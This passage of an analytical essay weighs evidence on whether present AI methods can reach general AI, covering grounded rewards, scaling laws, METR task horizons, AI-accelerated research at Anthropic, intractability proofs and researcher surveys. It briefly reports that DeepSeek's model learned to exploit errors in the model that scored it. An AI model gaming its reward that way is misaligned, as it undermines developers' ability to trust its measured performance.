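Silver and Sutton therefore propose "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. If a user asks for help with fitness, a neural network might combine her heart rate, sleep and step counts into a single reward. The user then reports how satisfied she is, and the system adjusts the combination. They argue that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning in this way. People's reactions may also count as grounded rewards. For example, it is better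 for a cook to learn from whether someone enjoyed a cake than from an expert's opinion of the recipe.

This removes much of the expert's work, but someone still has to state the goal, collect suitable measurements and notice when the reward no longer matches what the user wanted. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that correcting the reward by trial and error does not guarantee a perfect match. DeepSeek's model, for example, learned to exploit errors in the trained model that scored it. The essay also contains no experiment in which a system learned an open-ended job from a grounded reward.

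Language models can use an expert's criteria to grade work such as reports, where no single answer is right but experts can describe a good one. However, developers then need new criteria for each kind of task, which is the sort of human input that should disappear if the argument is right. A model could write the criteria, but its blind spots might then affect both the answers and the grades.

Developers may also hope that skills learned in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and code, will transfer to other fields. A model that learns to test its own steps in mathematics might do the same with a legal argument. If this works well enough, most fields won't need their own rewards, and developers won't have to remove human input field by field. Success in mathematics and code alone cannot show that skills transfer in this way.

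### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton does not think language models are the best confirmation of *The Bitter Lesson*, although people often cite them as such because a simple training method improved enormously with more computation. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he accepted that they use massive computation but said they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected them to reach the limits of available text and then be surpassed by systems that learn from experience.

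Sutton also had a more basic complaint, that a language model learns what a person would say next, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. He argued that without a goal no action is right or wrong, so the model has nothing to learn from in its interactions with the world. *The Bitter Lesson* ends with the same idea, calling for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

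One answer is that "The Bitter Lesson" criticised researchers for building their own theories of how minds work into their systems. Nobody writes a theory of grammar or chemistry into a language model. The network learns patterns from text using a general method, so in this respect it follows the lesson. But this does not address Sutton's worry about running out of text.

After the interview, Patel also replied that imitation and reinforcement learning work well together. R1-Zero is evidence for this, since its training started from a base model that could already solve some of the problems. Reinforcement learning also gave the model a goal, which partly addresses Sutton's complaint, but only for tasks with a usable reward.

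In the blog post *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy added that animals do not start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can soon run beside its mother because evolution prepared its brain. It has not had time to learn this by trial and error. Karpathy regards pretraining on text as a crude replacement for that preparation.

The leading systems of late 2026 are still language models, and reward-based training has made them much better at mathematics and programming. This fits Patel's view better than the idea that language models are a dead end. It also fits Sutton's essay with Silver, which treats DeepSeek's work as an early sign of the change both men expect. Still, some optimists cite Sutton's history of AI to argue that language models will become general learners, a conclusion he rejects.

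### From insect brains to human brains

Alexander's main reason for thinking the path to AGI was straight came from biology. He wrote that human brains are remarkably similar to rat brains, only much bigger, and even a little similar to insect brains. It seemed to him that scaling up a basic working brain produces human-like intelligence. If an artificial network is the same sort of "blob", making it bigger should have a similar effect.

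The comparison works best if the brain learns most of what it can do. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay written soon after deep learning mastered Atari games, argues that people are born with machinery for learning and reward, a rough brain layout and a few simple circuits, and learn nearly everything else. It cites a 2000 experiment by Sharma and colleagues, who rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That part developed the features of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Similarly, some blind people who find their way by echoes use brain areas that normally process sight.

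Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold nearly the opposite view, that the mind consists largely of specialised programs which evolved for tasks such as recognising faces and avoiding predators. The essay's author admits that the same brain areas do the same jobs in almost everyone, which seems to support their view. But he points out that the genome holds far too little information to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections.

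Even if Alexander is right, his comparison is open to the objection that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to design the brain's learning algorithm. Making a rat's brain bigger may have worked because the algorithm was already very good, and this does not show that gradient descent on a transformer is good enough to scale in the same way. Size alone is also not enough, since elephants have larger brains than people. Alexander himself thought people's faster learning at chess probably meant that their blob was better, though he added that it might only be bigger.

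The usual reply is that engineers can do the work that evolution did. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the human genome to the code for training a network, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. In this comparison, engineers take the place of evolution by writing the code, just as they designed aircraft by studying flight rather than by an evolutionary search. The paper also argues that learning algorithms are particularly suitable for human design, because they rest on a few simple principles but take so long to run that an automatic search through many candidates would require a huge amount of computation.

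He knew of no important learning algorithm that a machine had found. In 2025, DeepMind's researchers used an automated search to discover a reinforcement learning rule, which is a partial exception because people designed the search. The discovery makes the reply stronger, because better algorithms can now come from automated search as well as from people.

But the reply defends AGI in general more than current methods. Its author expected that people would still have to invent better algorithms than the transformer. If he is right, scaling up today's networks will not be enough, and how soon AGI arrives will depend on how fast researchers find those algorithms.

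### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems might find those ideas themselves, and might also build the environments, write the graders and choose the data that people now supply. This newest version of the argument gives optimists a reason to expect the remaining steps soon. Anthropic uses the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that "we are not there yet."

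Anthropic's engineers were then producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. The company also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and notes that nobody had audited the figures. Speed is very easy to measure, so one would expect rapid progress on this kind of task.

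In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work in both cases, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern for well-defined tasks lasting a few days. But people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours, so counting only successes leaves out a good deal of human work.

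*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested something closer to independent research by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents would fail, but they suggest that writing and running the code can be easier to automate than choosing worthwhile experiments and drawing sound conclusions.

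### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The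 drop to 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. It may also mean that Anthropic prepares its models less for such tests than other companies do, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Part of the reasoning, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted.

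Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. The blogger thezvi accepts METR's conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but says that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends partly on internal models that the public can't test.

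Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company did not believe that AI had made its research twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this claim on the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen from existing ones.

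For now, AI mainly makes human researchers faster rather than replacing them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

It is also unclear how much the acceleration has to do with general learning. The index consists of well-specified tasks, many with clear answers. Doubling the speed of progress on these tasks would bring AGI closer if such progress leads to AGI. But if AGI requires an ability that current systems lack and the index does not measure, scores could rise quickly without it. Faster research might also help people discover what is missing, but METR did not measure that.

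### Limits from economics

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tried to calculate how much AI must be helping if overall progress has doubled. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If each normally contributes half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times faster than usual for total growth to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

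Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

To double or triple the rate without extra computing power, labour must become 4 to 9 times as effective. Researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

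Her estimate is close to what some Anthropic employees report. In informal polls and interviews, users of the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. But the agreement is weak support for either number. Tripling algorithmic progress would require labour to be 39 times as effective if labour's exponent were 0.3 instead of one half, but less than 5 times as effective if it were 0.7. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. When Anthropic's staff earlier reported a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast.

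Economists' most direct objection is that labour may not be able to replace computing power beyond a certain point. Suppose researchers spend half of a project thinking and coding, and the other half waiting for experiments they cannot shorten. Even instant thinking and coding would only double the project's speed. AI may partly overcome this limit by choosing better experiments or running them with less computing power. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details of that analysis too.

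The other main objection is that ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If each doubling also makes research twice as fast, and the first takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that less than 7, so progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the doublings take 12, 15 and almost 19 months, so progress slows down even though AI is helping. Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation of the present acceleration gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. One year of partly hidden data is not enough to tell which of these patterns will hold.

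Some work will take time however capable the researchers are. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug designed by AI would still need real-world trials, and they think such delays may naturally slow self-improvement. Learning from experience in general involves similar delays, because a system that needs to see how its advice turned out after a year has to wait a year.

Companies and governments can also deliberately slow AI development. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The company also keeps each new frontier model out of most research on its successors for 14 days. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its successor alone but may soon be able to.

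## The counterargument that no route to general AI has been shown

Faster research brings AGI closer only if it is heading in the right direction. Sceptics reply that nobody has shown a route from present methods to AGI. People often confuse this claim with two stronger ones:

| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has shown a route | A thorough search that finds no adequate recipe, trend or theory | One adequate recipe, trend or theory |
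| AGI needs a new idea | Evidence that present methods fall short at any affordable scale | AGI built with present methods |
| No practical route exists | A proof that covers every practical method | AGI built by any method |

The claim that nobody has shown a route is the easiest to defend, because it only concerns what people know today. It could be true even if present methods were enough, since engineers sometimes succeed before anyone can show that they will. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, goes further and thinks AGI needs a new idea. Fortune (2025) reported that when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said just making LLMs bigger would not produce human-level AI. The lack of a known route does not support that claim, which requires evidence about what LLMs cannot do.

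### The builder and his pile of rocks

In the 2021 discussion of Acemoglu's article, the reader who defended "no known path" imagined a Stone Age man who has built a small tower of rocks and then has a vision of the Burj Khalifa, Dubai's 828-metre skyscraper. It looks to him like his own tower, only much taller and thinner, so he concludes that he needs more rocks. But no amount of rock will make such a thin tower. His descendants first have to learn to smelt iron, make steel and calculate forces, and nothing about a pile of rocks would lead him to study the chemistry of iron ore.

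The analogy is right that steady improvement can stop short of the goal. Each rock makes the pile a little higher, so its height would increase steadily until the pile started to collapse. The analogy is also right that the missing idea may come from a field that seems unrelated.

But the story is convincing because we know how strong stone is and the builder doesn't, so we can tell that his plan will fail. Nobody has a comparable figure for neural networks, and comparing them to rocks assumes the conclusion. An engineer in 1960 who had seen a chip with a handful of transistors and imagined one with billions would have seemed just as naive. Manufacturers eventually built such chips by improving the same basic device for decades, although they had to invent many new techniques to do it.

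AI researchers also have an example the builder lacked, the human brain, though how closely artificial networks resemble it is part of the dispute.

A pile of loose rock could reach 828 metres, though not as a slim tower. Loose rock settles at a slope of a little under 40 degrees, so the pile would need a base about two kilometres wide. Similarly, present methods might reach human skill at a great many tasks with enormous amounts of data and computing, and still never learn as efficiently as a person. Whether that would count as success depends on the definition of AGI.

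### What would count as a demonstrated route

The counterargument asks only for a demonstrated route to AGI, which could exist before AGI itself does. When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had sent one astronaut into space, for 15 minutes. But engineers already had an equation linking a rocket's fuel to its final speed, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published in 1903. They could calculate how big a rocket the whole journey needed, even though much of the engineering was still to be done.

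A route to AGI could be a list of steps that someone could follow with known results. It could also be a trend in a measurement that tracks general ability, if there were good reason to expect the trend to continue far enough. Or it could be a theory that implies a certain method will produce AGI.

### The recipe that companies say they have

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has come closest to claiming a known route to AGI. "We are now confident we know how to build AGI," he wrote in January 2025, in a blog post quoted in ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026). The sentence continues "as we have traditionally understood it", which allows a modest definition of AGI. The next month he wrote only that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Fortune notes that such predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware.

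In 2026 Greg Brockman described himself as "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI within a couple of years, though in a "jagged" form, uneven across tasks. His percentage is hard to interpret without a scale, because the remaining 20 to 30% might require more of the same work or an invention that nobody has made.

Companies have published recipes for parts of the problem, such as DeepSeek's for training R1-Zero. No company has published one for a system that can learn whatever people can learn. A company may be keeping such a recipe secret for commercial reasons, but outsiders would then have no evidence of it beyond the company's word.

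Some of the companies' own researchers say that today's models lack necessary abilities. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads work on Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier. But he thinks they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, as The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports. His colleague Demis Hassabis said around the same time that AGI was possible within five years. They can both be right if Google finds the missing parts within that time. If the plan is to have AI systems find those parts, the method for building AGI still has to be discovered.

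### The trend in prediction loss

The most exact trend in AI concerns the loss of language models in pretraining. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The best fit had E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

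DeepMind's Chinchilla, the model that solved the causal puzzle with coloured shapes, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these numbers the formula gives

1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, which takes about 100 times as much computing, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The model would typically give the right token a probability of about 16 per cent instead of 14. Even infinite model size and data would raise this to only about 18 per cent.

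The formula has been very useful. It led DeepMind to conclude that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used, and its Chinchilla model did better than a model four times its size. But developers cannot tell from the loss what a model will be able to do. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a proof, and a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 1 per cent to nearly 100. This might make a model that was useless at mathematics excellent at it, yet it would lower the average loss by only about 0.0005, the same as if the model had learned some more football results.

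The formula also covers only pretraining, with the model tested on text similar to its training data. Much of the recent progress models have made in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning, which has a different objective.

A trend line is itself a fitted curve, and extending it is extrapolation. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that DeepMind's original curve fitted the data poorly. In their own fit, E, the loss that remains however far a model is scaled, is about 1.82. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training text, their curve predicts a loss of about 1.89, while the original predicts about 1.81, which is below the new limit. The two curves have the same form and describe much the same experiments, but they imply different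 limits to scaling.

Companies rarely publish their recent losses, so outsiders can't easily check whether the trend has continued. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI shared how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity is e^L, so losses of 1.94 and 1.81 correspond to about 6.9 and 6.1. It measures the same thing on another scale and is no easier to translate into abilities.

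### METR's task horizons

METR's time horizons come closer to measuring what a model can do. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then tries the tasks on a model. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and reads off the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and its later updates give these values:

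| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

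The first four values predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered METR's results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In the January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 onward, but every 89 days from 2024 onward. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated that the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time was doubling about every four months.

METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The best models had therefore reached the limit of what those tasks could reliably measure, so the trend cannot show how far newer models have passed it.

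Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take models about seven doublings. They would get there in late 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, and at the end of 2029 if each takes 196 days. The two dates come from the same measurements and differ only because the doubling times were fitted over different periods. Both extend the curve to tasks more than 100 times longer than METR can measure. The network that fitted a parabola well between −2 and 2 was extrapolating much less far when it gave 28 instead of 100 for the input 10.

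Still, exponential growth over seven years, from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of a working day or more, is much better evidence than a hunch. A sceptic who expects the growth to stop soon should explain why it would stop then and not earlier. A larger difficulty is that no particular horizon amounts to AGI. The tasks are well specified and a computer can score most of them, so the trend mainly measures skill at a kind of work that developers train for heavily. A year-long project would require much learning along the way, and success at many varied projects of that length would be some evidence of general learning, but METR's tasks do not yet include any.

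METR's November report on Anthropic has a different problem, which is that Anthropic removed key data from it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the report as the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario of rapidly self-improving AI, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. But one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra also wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". The trend may be real, but only one company can see it, so it does not demonstrate a route to general AI to anyone else.

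### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

The universal approximation theorem does little to support optimism about general AI, and some theoretical work challenges that optimism. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claim to prove that building systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI systems people create in the short run are "at best decoys".

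A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs more than 10^30, too many for any computer to finish in practice.

The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each consisting of a situation s and what a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which

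probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

B is the set of all possible responses, B_s is the set of suitable responses in situation s, and the vertical bars stand for the number of responses in a set. The fraction is the chance that a random response is suitable. If 10 out of 1,000 possible responses are suitable, the program only has to give a suitable one slightly more than 1 per cent of the time. The margin ε can be small, though it must not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. The theorem is that no practical method can guarantee finding a program that does even slightly better than chance in this sense.

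The proof links Dr Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings of zeros and ones, each with an answer of 0 or 1. Either some short program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the solver has to find out which. Earlier work in the theory of computation had shown that this problem is intractable.

Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program does better than chance, a perfect short program exists, and if it doesn't, none exists. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr Ingenia can't have such a method.

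Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly, so the proof needs a method that learns from any such source. Dr Ingenia only needs a method that learns from human behaviour. A method could do this well and still fail on the strings, in which case the proof reaches no contradiction.

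Guerzhoy shows how much depends on this assumption by replacing human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet photographs. The same proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would even apply to deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is trivial.

Human behaviour, like photographs, is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and writers mostly produce grammatical sentences. The sources that learning algorithms are known to fail on are things like cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data so that nobody can work backwards from the result. Guerzhoy compares the proof to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because it belongs to a class that includes hard ones.

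A defender might answer that people can carry out any algorithm, including a cryptographic one, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out such algorithms in their heads, because they can hold so little in memory. If they use pen and paper and the data include their written steps, learning may become much easier, as it did for the parity problem. A machine also could not predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but that failure would hardly make it less human-like.

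A 2024 report on Neerlandistiek, a Dutch website about language and literature, states van Rooij's theorem more carefully than the paper's abstract does. It describes learning a model of human cognition as intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". With this condition, the theorem resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, since both concern learners that must cope with every possibility. Real learners have an inductive bias, which is such an assumption. Children learn to behave like people within a few years, using brains that evolution prepared for the task, so at least one suitable bias exists. The theorem does not determine whether engineers can find another, or whether transformers already have one.

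Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Their proof does not rule out a practical route to AGI, but no theory shows one either.

### Gary Marcus from 2018 to 2026

Gary Marcus has long argued publicly that AGI needs something besides deep learning. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten problems with deep learning, including that networks need too much data, transfer poorly to new situations and do not separate causes from correlations. He wanted researchers to combine deep learning with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to variables, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do.

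In his March 2022 Nautilus article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus objected to treating scaling laws as laws of nature. He repeated the point at the Royal Society in October 2025, calling them "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", the trend in the number of transistors on a chip. R&D World reports that he also described LLMs as "deeply flawed imitators" and the investment in them as "literally a trillion dollar bet". He complained that for a quarter of a century people had been telling him that a little more data would solve the problem next year.

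Marcus was right about reliability. Before GPT-4 came out in 2023, he predicted that it would still state falsehoods with confidence, and it did, as have its successors. He was also partly right about scaling. When GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, it was the largest model OpenAI had released, but it improved less than many people had expected. The large gains of that year came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The scaling formula also implies shrinking returns, since multiplying Chinchilla's computing by 100 would lower its loss by only about 0.12.

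The 2022 prediction of a "wall" was wrong, though, as a forecast about deep learning in general. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete in METR's tests has grown more than 200-fold since GPT-4, and the leading systems are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. A year after Marcus said at the Royal Society that he thought the scaling trend had already begun to fade, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tests was about twice as fast as before.

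Marcus's call for symbolic methods is harder to judge. Today's systems do combine networks with symbolic tools, which he can fairly count in his favour. They write and run programs, and some check their proofs with formal software. But the networks learned to use these tools through ordinary training, without the new kind of architecture that many advocates of such methods had in mind.

In May 2022 Marcus also made five predictions about what AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was that it would be unable to turn arbitrary written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. According to thezvi, Claude and Levent Alpoge have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the machine-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If this report is correct, the prediction looks likely to fail three years early, though writing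 one such proof is not the same as translating any proof. His prediction that no AI would be able to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen looks much safer.

### What researchers believe

Many AI researchers share Marcus's doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers about AGI for a report published in March 2025. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the report and drew on a survey with 475 respondents. In the AAAI report, 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Over 60 per cent also expected that a system approaching human-like reasoning would need symbolic methods, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language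 models achieving AGI*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, told New Scientist, in a remark repeated by TechSpot, that the huge investment in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him.

The 76 per cent may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which subjects to answer questions about. Only 31 per cent, for example, answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The sample was also mostly academic, with 67 per cent from universities and 19 per cent from companies, according to van der Weij. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were just appearing. The wording also affects the result, because someone who expects a modified transformer to reach AGI could still answer that scaling up current approaches will not.

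O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a much larger survey, of 4,260 researchers, in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Of these, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest did neither. This result is compatible with the smaller survey, because a person can believe both that AGI is inevitable and that it needs a new idea. The questionnaire did not define AGI, and the researchers answered it in June and July 2024. The team had invited almost 100,000 people who had posted recent papers, and only about 4 per cent gave usable answers.

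In the most recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned only 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. About 52 per cent thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19 per cent thought current methods are enough and 26 per cent thought they might be. Only 4 per cent thought AGI could never be built. The fall from 76 to 52 per cent does not show that researchers have changed their minds, since the questions and the samples were different.

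The same respondents were optimistic about timing. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, another 24 per cent expected it within two years, and 19 per cent expected it in three to five. These groups total 68 people, while 54 people thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. If everybody answered both questions, at least 19 of the 103 respondents thought both that AGI needs such a breakthrough and that it is already here or at most five years away.

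Surveys like these show that doubt about scaling is common among researchers. They are weaker evidence about whether the doubters are right, since few respondents train the largest models and nobody has a record of successful AGI forecasts. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters because doing so hides how uncertain and divided they are.

### Techniques that worked before anyone understood them

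Optimists can accept that nobody has shown a route and reply that inventors have often succeeded without one. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot explained in 1824 what limits the efficiency of such engines. Deep learning is another example, because engineers made huge networks work while the theory of the time suggested they would overfit.

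Powered flight is the best-known case. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in 1901 that a useful flying machine would require discovering a new metal or a new force. In December 1903 the Wright brothers flew with ordinary materials and a petrol engine. They did not need a satisfactory mathematical theory of how wings produce lift, which physicists worked out only over the following 15 years.

The history of flight also shows that scaling up a working design can fail. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unmanned steam-powered models for more than half a mile in 1896. He then built a much larger version with a powerful engine to carry a pilot, and it crashed into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. The Wrights concentrated on a problem Langley had neglected, how a pilot balances and steers the machine. They also measured the lift of about 200 small wings in a home-made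 wind tunnel. They had no complete theory, but they had good measurements and had found the missing idea.

The Wright brothers flew nine days after Langley's second crash. During those nine days, a newspaper reader would have had good reason to think that nobody knew how to build an aeroplane, and could not have known that one would soon fly.

Such examples prove less than they seem to, because people remember the inventions that worked. Alchemists also experimented for centuries without a sound theory, and they never turned lead into gold. Still, the examples show that "this will not work soon" does not follow from "nobody can show how this will work".

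### How long an unclear route might be

Scott Alexander tried to put numbers on this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new idea as important as the transformer, which appeared nine years earlier. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which assumes that something that has lasted for t years will probably last about as long again. As a formula,

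chance of waiting more than x further years = t / (t + x)

With t = 9, there is an even chance that the next such idea will arrive within nine years and a 25 per cent chance that it will arrive within three. If AGI needs an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is an even chance of one within 16 years and a 25 per cent chance within about five. He points out that people who expect LLMs to become AGI also think it will take about three to five years. So even someone who is sure that LLMs will not lead to AGI should not assume that AGI is far off.

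By the same formula, there is also a 25 per cent chance that the next idea like the transformer is more than 27 years away, and the same chance that the next one like deep learning is more than 48 years away. Alexander expects faster progress because there are now far more AI researchers and they will soon have AI systems to help them. But the calculation assumes that one new idea is enough, and its result depends on which discoveries are included and how important they seem in hindsight. It works best as a reply to people who think that if AGI needs a new idea, AGI is far away.

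Alexander also expects little delay between the new idea and its full use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he thinks companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. If scaling stopped working, he expects companies would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, and progress would then continue from where it had left off. This would require one of those ideas to be the right one. The Stone Age builder could also have tried bigger rocks or a wider base when his pile stopped growing, but iron ore would not have been among his ideas.

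## Abilities that critics say the methods lack

If AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, people should have abilities that current methods fail to produce. Critics most often name four: discovering something new, learning from little data, continuing to learn after training, and acting in the physical world.

### New results in mathematics

In a 2023 podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei why language models, which had memorised so much of human knowledge, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Critics who think that trained networks only interpolate would answer that such networks cannot make discoveries. Mathematics is a good place to test this claim, because a proof is either valid or not and experts know fairly well what was proved before.

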